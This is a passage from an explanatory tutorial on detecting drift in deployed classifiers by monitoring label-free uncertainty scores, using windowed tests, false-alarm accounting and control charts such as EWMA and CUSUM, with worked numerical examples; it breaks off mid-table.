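# Turning a model's uncertainty scores into monitoring alarms over time

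## What does it mean to raise an alarm on a stream of uncertainty scores?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as card payments into fraudulent and genuine ones. Before release, its developers measure its accuracy on examples whose correct classes, called labels, they already know. After release, the world that produces the inputs changes, and this measurement gradually stops describing how accurate the model is in use. A monitoring alarm is a rule for deciding from new data when something has changed enough for people to investigate.

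An uncertainty score is a number that the system computes for one input without its true label. Here, a higher score always means a more uncertain prediction or a more unfamiliar input. A busy system produces thousands of scores a day, and the alarm has to turn them into a repeated decision about whether to carry on or call someone, for as long as the model is in service. The statistical methods for this are older than machine learning. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods that engineers have long used in industrial quality control and now also apply to power networks and seismology.

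### Labels arrive late, or never

The direct way to monitor a classifier is to compare its predictions with the true labels, but those labels often arrive late. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives several examples: a bank can confirm a fraud only after the dispute ends, a diagnosis depends on laboratory results, and a loan defaults months after the lender approved it. Some labels never arrive. A lender does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so the model's decisions determine which cases get labels, and the labeled cases no longer fairly represent the rest.

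Even when a label can be obtained, someone may have to produce it. Hospitals check their radiology models against labels that radiologists make by hand, which *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes as laborious. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation and recorded how long outcome labels typically took to arrive: 24 to 72 hours for a model that predicts patient deterioration, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for a risk model based on scans, and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic aid. Delays will differ at other hospitals, but these tasks seem ordinary.

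Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how this delay affects an alarm that sounds when precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, falls more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the alarm sounded soon after the model began to degrade. It never sounded before the simulation ended when labels were delayed by months to years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes. A longer simulation would presumably have produced an alarm eventually, but long after the damage had occurred.

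An uncertainty score has no such delay. It comes with the prediction, for every input, including the rejected loan applicants.

### Four ways to score one input

Most classifiers assign a probability to every class and predict the class with the highest probability, p₁. The second-highest probability is p₂. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) gives formulas for several scores built from the class probabilities. Monitoring mostly needs three of them.

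The simplest is 1 minus the top-class probability:

u = 1 − p₁

If the model's probabilities were exactly right, this would be the chance that the prediction is wrong. The margin is the gap between the two leading classes:

m = p₁ − p₂

A large margin means confidence, so a monitor that treats high values as uncertain has to turn it round and use 1 − m. Entropy takes account of all the classes:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

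It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when k classes share the probability equally.

Take a prediction with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an example from DataEval's *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, part of the documentation of a software toolkit. One minus the top-class probability is 0.3 and the margin is 0.5. The entropy is 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.16 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 for three classes. DataEval's page also has a more confident prediction and a less confident one, and the same arithmetic gives:

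| Class probabilities | 1 − top-class probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.56 |

The three scores agree on the order here, but they don't always. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top-class probability, but the first is more uncertain by margin (0 against 0.25) and less uncertain by entropy (1 bit against 1.5).

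An out-of-distribution score asks for no class probabilities. It measures how far an input lies from the data on which the developers trained the model. In a simple version,

d(x) = minᵢ ‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖

where z(x) is the list of numbers by which the model represents the input x internally, and the minimum runs over the training examples xᵢ. Clinical imaging is one field where researchers have joined distances of this general type to the control methods of industrial statistics, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes in its review of earlier work.

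A model's uncertainty score can rise much less than its error rate. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) compares the two for one classifier trained on early Telegram data and another trained on early Reddit data, both left unchanged after training. On Telegram, the mean score, measured as 1 minus the top-class probability, rose from 0.212 in January to 0.242 in May, while the error rate rose from 0.134 to 0.346. On Reddit, the mean score rose from 0.241 in 2019 to 0.268 in 2023, while the error rate rose from 0.153 to 0.345. Each score rose by only about 0.03 while the error rate more than doubled. The Telegram score also peaked in March, while the error kept rising. Five periods on each of two data sets are limited evidence, but they suggest treating a rise in the score as a sign of change and not as a measure of lost accuracy.

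### The four parts of an alarm

As a running example, suppose a classifier handles 10,000 inputs a day, in 100 batches of 100. Its uncertainty score is 1 minus the top-class probability. Under normal conditions, the scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

Every alarm on a model's uncertainty scores needs four parts. The first is the score for each input. The second is a statistic that combines scores over time, such as the mean of each batch. The third is a reference to compare that statistic with, drawn from a reference period when the operators take the data to be normal. They can freeze this sample once (a fixed reference) or let it move forward in time behind the recent data (a moving reference). DataEval's documentation advises keeping the reference separate from the training data, because models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, and a reference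 made of those examples would make ordinary traffic look uncertain. The fourth part is a threshold, the value of the statistic that triggers the alarm.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, describe a similar scheme for detectors in general, but divide it into different steps: the detector chooses the stretches of data, summarises each, measures the distance between the summaries, and puts that distance on a common scale such as a p-value. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, show one way to set a threshold. They draw many samples from healthy data held back from training, compute the statistic on each, and set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of the values exceeds it. That share is the false-alarm rate of a single test. Repeating the test every day makes the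 chance of at least one false alarm during the deployment higher than that rate.

In the example, a batch mean averages 100 scores, so its standard deviation is 0.15/√100 = 0.015 if the inputs are independent. Inputs in real traffic often aren't. On Elec2, a stream of electricity-market data, Prati and de Faria found that the variance of a running average of a classifier's errors was about nine times what independence would imply. They caution that some of the excess may be real drift. If the variance of the batch means in the example were also nine times as large, their standard deviation would be three times as large, 0.045.

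Now let a new type of input appear, with a mean score of 0.40, and let it make up 5% of the traffic. The batch mean becomes

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.115

which is 0.015 above normal, or exactly one batch standard deviation. If healthy batch means follow a bell curve, about one healthy batch in six is at least that high, so a single batch at 0.115 tells the operators next to nothing. Over a full day the picture is different. The mean of 10,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 0.0015, and the same shift is ten times that.

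### One odd input and a changed stream

Many systems also use these scores to pick out individual inputs that a person should check. A healthy stream can contain odd inputs, so flagging one does not imply that the stream has changed. If the healthy scores in the example follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with the mean and spread given above, about 6% of them exceed 0.40. A rule that sends every input scoring above 0.40 to a human reviewer would then send about 600 a day even when the stream is healthy.

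Conversely, all the scores can rise by an amount too small to make any single input look odd, but large enough to move the daily mean well outside its normal range. Hinder and colleagues explicitly link anomaly detection to drift detection. A model built to spot anomalies scores each point, and a rise in the mean of those scores is a sign of drift.

### Kinds of change

Hinder and colleagues use "drift" for any change over time in the process that generates the data, and they first classify it by how it unfolds. Abrupt drift is a lasting switch from the old distribution to a new one at a single moment, as might happen when a hospital replaces its scanner overnight. Slow drift extends over many steps and has two forms. In what the survey calls gradual drift, inputs come from both distributions during the transition, with changing probabilities. The new input type in the example would fit this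 description if its share rose from zero to 5% over several weeks. In incremental drift, the distribution itself changes smoothly, as when dirt builds up on a lens and every image gets a little harder to classify.

Gradual and incremental drift can both raise the batch mean from 0.10 to 0.115 along the same path, so an alarm on the mean alone cannot distinguish them. The individual scores might, because gradual drift adds a group of high scores and leaves the rest unchanged, while incremental drift shifts all the scores. Recurring drift, such as a seasonal pattern, may not be a fault, but it will look like one if the reference period is too short to contain the pattern. Terminology varies, and some authors use "drift" only for slow changes and call an abrupt change a "shift".

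The change may be in the inputs, with some kinds of case becoming more common and others rarer, or in the relation between inputs and labels, so that the same input now has a different correct label. Solozobov gives the example of fraud, where criminals change their methods while their payments still look legitimate. A change in this relation alone can be detected only with labels. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), altering only the labels left every label-free measure unchanged. Changes in the inputs can be detected without labels, but as Nguyen and colleagues stress, only some of them harm the model.

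### False alarms and delay

A false alarm is an alarm that sounds before any change has happened. The average run length, ARL0, is the expected number of monitoring steps before a false alarm when nothing ever changes, and the false-alarm rate is its reciprocal. With one step per batch and 100 batches a day, an ARL0 of 10,000 means a false alarm about once every 100 days on average.

The other measure is the probability of any false alarm within a stated period. If every batch carries the same small risk, an ARL0 of 10,000 gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days and a 97% chance within a year. If the risk is unequal, the same ARL0 can allow a much higher chance of an early false alarm. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at the first batch half of the time, and otherwise waits until batch 20,000, also has an ARL0 of about 10,000. *Non-partitioned e-detectors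 for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses a class of detectors that rules this out. Their ARL0 is at least a chosen number A, and the chance of a false alarm by batch m is at most m/A, which is 30% for the first 30 days if A is 10,000. The strictest version of the measure limits the chance that a false alarm ever happens.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a change and the alarm. It varies from run to run, so authors report an average, but they define it differently, and delays from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match. Saha and Ramdas take the mean delay for a change at a given time, leaving out runs in which the alarm sounded before the change. Xie and colleagues describe two more demanding versions. One assumes the change begins at the worst possible time, and the other also assumes the worst possible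 data before it.

These measures all depend on the threshold. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of random numbers whose mean rises at step 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, the same size as the shift in the example when measured against single scores. The rise is too small to see by looking at the numbers. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM, a method that keeps a running sum of the evidence for change, detected it 60 steps later. A threshold of 1 would have shortened the delay, but it would also have raised a false alarm at step 112. This is only one simulated run, but in general a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. In the example, a delay of 100 batches is a day of traffic, so about 500 predictions on the new type of input would already be in use before anyone investigates.

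## Why not simply test each day's scores against a healthy baseline?

Testing scores against a healthy baseline every day lets false alarms accumulate. A test that raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy days will raise about 18 in a year, even though each single comparison works as intended.

### Three statistics for a window of scores

A windowed test computes a statistic from the last w scores and compares it with the reference. If no alarm sounds, the window moves forward and the test runs again. The choice of statistic determines which changes the test can detect.

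The window mean is easy to put on a common scale:

z = (window mean − 0.10) / (0.15/√w)

Here 0.10 and 0.15 are the healthy mean and standard deviation from the running example, and the formula assumes independent inputs. A test at the 5% level that looks only for increases raises an alarm when z exceeds 1.645, which for a full day of 10,000 scores means a daily mean above 0.1025. The new input type in the example raises the mean to 0.115, so the test would detect it on practically any full day. But if the model becomes less certain about some inputs and more certain about others, the test can miss the change, because the mean can stay at 0.10 while the scores spread out.

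The share of scores above a cut-off responds to changes at the uncertain end of the distribution. In the example, about 6% of healthy scores exceed 0.40, and the daily share has a standard deviation of about 0.24 percentage points. If half of the new inputs score above 0.40, the share rises to about 8.2%, which is again far outside the normal range. The share does not change when scores move without crossing the cut-off, even if those of some group of inputs rise from 0.05 to 0.35.

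The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (KS test) compares whole distributions. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x, and F_recent(x) the same share for the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = maxₓ |F_ref(x) − F_recent(x)|

Suppose the reference scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.31, and the recent ones are 0.03, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50. At x = 0.08, four of the five reference scores lie at or below x, but only one of the recent scores does, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. No other x gives a larger gap, so D = 0.6. Even two samples of five from the same distribution differ by at least this much about 36% of the time.

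For large samples of sizes n and m, the KS test's threshold at the 5% level is roughly 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). With 10,000 reference scores, it is about 0.14 for a single batch and 0.019 for a full day. An input type that makes up 5% of traffic can change the share of scores below any x by at most 0.05, however uncertain the model is about it. The test therefore has little chance of detecting it in one batch, but can do so with a full day's data. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes the KS test as most sensitive in the middle of the distribution and less sensitive in the tails. For rare extreme values, it recommends the Anderson-Darling test, which gives the tails more weight but may also react to harmless noise there.

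### Fixed and moving references

Besides the fixed reference, Hinder and colleagues describe two references that change as data arrive. A growing window keeps its starting point and adds new data, and a sliding window keeps its length and moves along the stream.

With a fixed reference, a change stays visible for as long as it lasts. But any error in the healthy sample affects every later test. Suppose the operators use one day of scores as the reference, and its mean happens to be 0.0985, one standard deviation too low. If they treat this mean as exact, a daily test at the 5% level will raise a false alarm on about 26% of healthy days.

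A moving reference adapts to harmless changes such as seasons, but it leaves little time to raise an alarm. If the operators compare each day with the day before, an abrupt change at midnight stands out for only one day, because from the second day both samples contain it. If the scores rise slowly, the reference rises with them and can hide the drift. The comparison is also noisier, because the difference between two daily means has a standard deviation of 0.0021, against 0.0015 for one daily mean.

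A badly placed boundary between the two samples leaves both with a mix of old and new data. Hinder and colleagues warn that this mixing can make drift undetectable in severe cases, although they cite theoretical work suggesting that it isn't a problem in practice.

### Noise against delay

Windows can be separate, with one test a day on that day's scores, or they can overlap. In the example, a one-day window could move forward after every batch, dropping the oldest 100 scores and adding the newest 100. The operators then don't have to wait until the end of the day for a result, but consecutive tests share 99% of their data.

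A longer window averages out more noise, but takes longer to fill with changed data. The table shows both effects for a test that runs after every batch and compares the window mean with a fixed reference. The alarm limit is three standard deviations above 0.10. The mean score rises to 0.115 if the new input type makes up 5% of traffic, and to 0.160 if it makes up 20%. The delay is the number of batches until the expected window mean reaches the limit, and individual runs would vary around it.

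| Window length | Alarm limit | Delay if the mean rises to 0.115 | Delay if the mean rises to 0.160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 batch | 0.1450 | Never reached | 1 batch |
| 10 batches | 0.1142 | 10 batches | 3 batches |
| 100 batches (1 day) | 0.1045 | 30 batches | 8 batches |
| 1,000 batches (10 days) | 0.1014 | 95 batches | 24 batches |

No single window length suits both changes. A window of one batch is best for the large change but would detect the small one only by chance. Ten batches looks best for the small change, but the limit is then so close to 0.115 that detection would take much longer in many runs. Some detectors avoid the choice by adjusting the window length as data arrive.

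Very long windows also trigger alarms for changes too small to matter. With a million scores, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.00015, so a rise from 0.1000 to 0.1005 would exceed a three-standard-deviation limit. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) proposes choosing a tolerance Δ in advance and testing whether the monitored quantity, which can be the model's confidence, has moved by more than Δ. DataEval uses a cruder method in one of its detectors, which measures how badly a network trained on normal data reconstructs each new input. The test caps the sample size used in its calculation at 75, so the mean error has to shift by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, however many inputs there are. In the example, this rule would usually miss the new input type at 5% of traffic, which shifts the mean by only 0.1 standard deviations.

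### How false alarms accumulate

If each test has a false-alarm rate of α and the tests are independent, the chance that m tests on unchanged data produce at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* that 81 tests at the 5% level have a 98.4% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In the running example, one test a day gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Testing every batch separately gives a 99.4% chance on the first day.

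Ackerman and colleagues also simulated tests that share data. They drew 100 independent numbers from a bell curve with a mean of zero. They tested whether the mean of the first 20 differed from zero, then the mean of the first 21, and so on up to all 100. This again makes 81 tests on data in which nothing changes. About 23% of the 10,000 runs contained at least one false alarm.

The figure is lower because overlapping tests tend to agree. The first 50 numbers and the first 51 have 50 in common, so if one sample passes the test, the other very probably does too. The overlap concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs without reducing their average number. The simulation averaged 4.08 false alarms per run, almost exactly the 81 × 0.05 = 4.05 expected from independent tests. Since 77% of the runs had none, the others averaged about 18.

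A growing sample is also a favourable case, because each new number moves the mean less than the one before. A sliding window drops old data, so a one-day window has completely new contents after a day, and the tests at the end of each day are independent. Those tests alone give a 79% chance of a false alarm within 30 days, and the overlapping tests in between can only raise that chance.

Dependence between the inputs themselves has a different effect, because it can make every single test less reliable. If the variance of the batch means were nine times what independence implies, a test designed for independent inputs would raise a false alarm on 29% of healthy batches instead of 5%. To correct for this, Heinrichs replaces the ordinary variance with the long-run variance, which adds up the covariances between observations at every distance in time:

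σ²_LR = Σₖ Cov(ε₀, εₖ)

Here εₖ is the random part of observation k, and the sum runs over all past and future k. Using this variance corrects the false-alarm rate of a single test, but repeating the test still accumulates false alarms.

### Three simple repairs

The easiest fix is a stricter significance level. In the simulation by Ackerman and colleagues, a level of 0.5% reduced the chance of any false alarm to 3.6%. With 81 independent tests, the same level would still give a 33% chance of at least one. A stricter level slows the accumulation of false alarms but doesn't limit their total.

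A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm across all the planned tests, however the tests depend on each other. The operators choose the overall chance they can accept and divide it by the number of tests. Suppose they accept a 5% chance and plan to run a one-day sliding window after every batch for a year, which makes 36,500 tests. Each test is then allowed a false-alarm chance of about 1 in 730,000, which raises the alarm limit from 1.645 to 4.69 standard deviations above the healthy mean. By the same calculation as in the table, the delay for the small change rises from 17 batches to 47. A ten-year plan would need a limit of 5.14 standard deviations and have a delay of 52 batches, only five more than the one-year plan.

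However, the calculation relies on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tail. At one test per batch, a healthy reference period would have to last 20 years to contain one event this rare on average. Uncertainty scores usually cluster near zero with a long tail of high values. If the scores in the example follow the beta distribution, batch means exceed such extreme limits several times as often as a bell curve predicts. The correction can also be too strict, because overlapping tests produce false alarms in bunches. Heinrichs expects it to be more conservative than a method that accounts for dependence over time.

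The larger problem comes when the deployment outlasts the one-year plan, because the whole 5% has been used up by then. If the operators keep testing at the same level or start a new one-year plan, the limit on the total chance of a false alarm rises to 10% after two years and 50% after ten. Heinrichs's method also needs a planned end, because its threshold depends on the length of the monitoring period, so a guarantee without an end date requires a different method.

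The last repair is to raise an alarm only after several exceedances in a row. If the batches are independent, a single batch mean exceeds the 5% limit by chance about once in 20 batches, while three consecutive means exceed it about once in 8,400 batches, or 84 days. For the small change, this rule has an average delay of about 76 batches, compared with about 268 for a single-batch limit with the same ARL0. For the large change, the rule takes at least three batches, while the single-batch limit takes fewer than two on average. The more flexible Western Electric rules, which Ackerman and colleagues mention, require some number of exceedances among the most recent observations.

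When windows overlap, requiring several exceedances in a row gives very little protection against false alarms. In the simulation, false alarms came in groups of about 18, so requiring three in a row would have stopped few of them.

Ackerman and colleagues chose a change point model instead. At each step, it splits the data so far at every possible point, compares the two parts, and keeps the largest difference. An alarm sounds if that difference exceeds a threshold, which rises over time so that the chance of a false alarm at the next step, given that none has sounded yet, stays constant. False alarms still accumulate, but at a rate the operators choose.

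### What a current library does

Many operators will use a ready-made test. The DataEval library's class for uncertainty drift computes the entropy of each prediction and runs a KS test against the reference, at the 5% level by default. The reference stays fixed unless the user sets a rule for updating it. Seldon's Alibi Detect library also uses a KS test for entropy, but it uses a chi-squared test for the margin.

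By default, DataEval applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of features in a test. Entropy is a single feature, so every call still uses the full 5%. According to the reference page for DataEval's general class of such tests, the tests limit false alerts to 5% when there is no drift, which is true of one call. The documentation describes no correction across calls, so an operator who runs the test every day should expect the 18 false alarms a year.

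The library can also divide a stream into chunks and flag each chunk whose statistic lies more than three standard deviations from the average of the reference chunks. DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data* demonstrates this on 5,823 images, with noise added to the last 60%. All four detectors flagged only the last three of the five chunks. But the limits come from just five reference chunks, which is very few for estimating a standard deviation. Even if the limits were perfect and the statistic followed a bell curve, one healthy chunk in 370 would fall outside them, or about one every four days at 100 chunks a day.

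The newest detector uses the Wasserstein distance, which for single scores is the area between the two samples' cumulative curves. It divides the distance from the reference to the new data by the distance from the reference to a second healthy sample. DataEval's default alarm threshold for this ratio is 1.4. In DataEval's *How to detect uncertainty drift with a MAITE model*, a handwritten-digit classifier gave a ratio of 1.07 on healthy digits and 18.48 on photographs of other objects. In DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty*, an object detector gave a ratio of 0.20 on healthy images and 3.43 on aerial images of the sea.

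These examples contain very large changes, and they provide little evidence of how often the detector raises false alarms. The second healthy sample is random. If it happens to resemble the reference closely, the denominator is small, and ordinary new data can repeatedly push the ratio above 1.4. When the new data and the second sample are both healthy and equally large, the ratio exceeds 1 half the time over repeated draws of both. The documentation gives no corresponding probability for 1.4, so operators would have to measure the false-alarm rate of even a single test on their own healthy data.

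## How do control charts and CUSUM build up evidence over time?

A control chart plots one statistic after every batch and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit. Factories have used such charts for about a century to check that machines still produce parts of the right size. Charts differ mainly in how much of the past their statistic includes. A window weights the last w scores equally and drops older ones. The EWMA and the CUSUM instead carry a single number from batch to batch, which lets evidence of a small change build up until the number crosses the limit.

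For a single batch, the standardised mean z from the previous section is:

z = (batch mean − 0.10) / 0.015

While the stream is healthy, z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the new input type makes up 5% of traffic, the mean rises to 1. The charts below detect only increases. Operators can run a second chart to detect decreases, but this roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

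### Three charts on the same ten batches

The Shewhart chart raises an alarm when the latest z exceeds a limit L. It ignores earlier values, so it is the same as the single-batch test from the previous section.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, mixes each new value with the previous average:

Zₜ = (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁ + λzₜ, with Z₀ = 0

With λ = 0.2, the latest batch has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, give 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for λ and choose 0.2. The standard deviation of Z after t batches is

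√[λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ)]

which soon settles at 1/3 for λ = 0.2. The alarm limit is a multiple of this standard deviation. Course notes from Montana State University recommend using the exact formula for the first few batches, when the limit is lower, because the chart then detects early changes sooner.

The CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with S₀ = 0

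CUSUM keeps a running sum across batches. For each batch, it adds the z-score minus an allowance k, and resets the sum to zero if it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

The table shows the three charts applied to ten invented batches. The new input type first appears in batch 4. The limits are 3.09 for the Shewhart chart, 0.99 for the EWMA, and h = 5 with k = 0.5 for the CUSUM. With these limits, each chart gives a false alarm about once in 1,000 healthy batches if z follows a bell curve.

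| Batch | Batch mean | z (Shewhart) | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1135 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.0820 | −1.2 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1045 | 0.3 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1225 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.1030 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.1315 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.1120 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.1240 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 0.1135 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.1285 | 1.9 | **1.07** | **5.5** |

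In batch 2, the CUSUM would be 0.4 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −1.3, so it resets to zero. From batch 4 it climbs, with one small drop, and in batch 10 it reaches 4.1 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 5.5 and triggers an alarm. The EWMA crosses its limit in the same batch. The Shewhart chart gives no alarm, because no batch comes close to 3.09. The seven changed batches happen to average 1.29 instead of 1, so the two alarms come a little earlier than they would on average.

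With the same limits, the average delays in batches are:

| Rise in the mean of z | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 208 | 42 | 38 |
| 1 | 55 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Using past scores helps a great deal in detecting small changes but slightly worsens detection of very large ones, so some operators add a Shewhart limit to a CUSUM. The EWMA and the CUSUM perform almost equally well here, but the EWMA can fall well below zero after a run of low scores, while the CUSUM cannot. If a change begins at that point, the EWMA has further to rise before it raises an alarm.

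### Where the allowance comes from

The CUSUM formula follows from a comparison of two explanations for each batch. Let f₀ be the probability density of z while the stream is healthy, and f₁ its density after the change. The log-likelihood ratio, log f₁(z)/f₀(z), is positive when the changed distribution explains the batch better and negative when the healthy one does. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the change raises the mean from 0 to δ, then

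log f₁(z)/f₀(z) = δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

Apart from the constant factor δ, this is z − k with k = δ/2, so the allowance k is half the shift the operators want to catch. A batch halfway between the two means fits both explanations equally well and adds zero to the sum. On average, healthy batches lower the sum by k and changed batches raise it by k. When δ = 1, the CUSUM in the table is exactly a sum of log-likelihood ratios.

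The stopping rule comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. The test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum leaves an interval. The tester accepts the second hypothesis if the sum leaves at the top and the first if it leaves at the bottom. Monitoring has to continue after a test accepts "healthy", since the stream may change later, so the CUSUM puts the lower boundary at zero and starts a new test whenever the sum gets there.

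In the ten batches, the first test covers batches 1 and 2, the second covers only batch 3, and the last starts with batch 4 and ends in the alarm. The start of the last test is also an estimate of when the change began, so investigators know where to look. The estimate is correct here, but with noisier data it can be several batches off.

Machine-learning software often includes the Page-Hinkley test, which is the same procedure in a different form. It never resets the sum. It adds up z − k from the beginning and subtracts the lowest value reached so far:

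PHₜ = mₜ − min(m₀, …, mₜ), where mₜ = Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ (zᵢ − k) and m₀ = 0

In the example, m is −1.5 after batch 3, its lowest point, and 4.0 after batch 10. The difference is 5.5, exactly the CUSUM.

The two give different results if the software replaces the fixed healthy mean with the running mean of all the data so far, as many versions do. If the monitor started at batch 1 with no earlier data, the running mean of z would reach 0.9 by batch 10, and the Page-Hinkley statistic would be only about 1.0. A long healthy history makes the running mean move much more slowly, so operators should build up that history before relying on the alarm. Neither procedure requires labels, and *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) uses both as baselines for a monitor that receives none after release.

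### Why rarer false alarms cost so little delay

A CUSUM's threshold h affects false alarms and delay very differently. Suppose the CUSUM adds up exact log-likelihood ratios. On healthy data, the likelihood ratio f₁(z)/f₀(z) averages exactly 1, so multiplying the ratios of successive batches is like letting a stake ride on a series of fair bets. The probability that such bets ever multiply the stake by eʰ is at most e⁻ʰ, so each of the Wald tests ends in a false alarm with at most that probability. On average, it therefore takes at least eʰ tests to produce a false alarm, and each test takes at least one batch, so ARL0 is at least eʰ.

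After the change, the sum rises in each batch by the average log-likelihood ratio of changed data. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a measure of how easily data from the new distribution can be told apart from the old:

D = ∫ f₁(x) log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx

Reaching h takes about h/D batches. Since ARL0 grows exponentially with h while the delay grows only in proportion to it, the delay grows with the logarithm of ARL0:

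delay ≈ log(ARL0) / D

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives both growth rates in this form. For a bell curve whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, the divergence D is δ²/2, which is 0.5 per batch in the running example. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds log(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 batches, to the delay, however rare they already are. The size of the shift affects the delay much more. Halving the shift cuts D to a quarter, so detection takes roughly four times as long.

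Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as ARL0 becomes large, no alarm rule can have a worst-case delay much below log(ARL0)/D, and that the CUSUM attains this bound. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, this was the first optimality result for this type of problem. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that for any chosen ARL0, large or small, the CUSUM with exactly that ARL0 has the shortest worst-case delay of all rules whose ARL0 is at least as large.

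"Worst case" here means the most demanding of the delay measures described earlier. For the CUSUM, the worst case occurs when the earlier data leave the sum at zero just as the change begins. Moshe Pollak's milder measure averages over the earlier data instead. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same lower bound of log(ARL0)/D for it. Under Pollak's measure, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is a close competitor to the CUSUM. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points of the change, while the CUSUM uses only the largest. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, report that both come within a constant of the best possible delay.

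Moustakides's result requires independent observations, a known distribution before the change, another known distribution after it, and a switch between them at a single moment. Real uncertainty scores meet these conditions only roughly. Operators have to estimate the healthy distribution from a reference period, they rarely know what the changed scores will look like, and slow drift has no single moment of change. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) points out that the classical theorems concern the true likelihood ratio. The paper gives only a bound on the extra delay for its own approximation and makes no claims about dependent data.

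If the variance of the batch means were again nine times what independence implies, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would raise a false alarm about every 11 batches instead of every 938. This calculation still treats the batches as independent of each other, so false alarms could be even more frequent if batches with high means tended to follow one another.

### Choosing h for the running example

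The inequality ARL0 ≥ eʰ is safe but loose. For h = 5 it guarantees only 148 batches. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, use a much closer approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985. For a one-sided CUSUM on standardised bell-curve data whose mean is μ, the average number of batches until an alarm is roughly

ARL ≈ [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²), where Δ = μ − k and b = h + 1.166

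The sum moves in jumps, so it usually lands some way past a boundary, and the 1.166 corrects for this. The same formula gives ARL0 when μ = 0 and the detection delay when μ is the changed mean. If Δ = 0, the formula becomes b².

For h = 5 and k = 0.5, b is 6.166. On healthy data Δ = −0.5, so ARL0 is (476.3 − 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 batches. After a shift of one standard deviation Δ = 0.5, so the delay is (0.002 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 10.3 batches. More exact numerical methods give 930 and 10.4. Chen and colleagues simulated a chart with an ARL0 of 200 and found that a shift of one standard deviation took 7.31 steps to detect on average. The formula gives 7.34.

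| Threshold h | ARL0 in batches | ARL0 in time | Delay for a one-standard-deviation shift |
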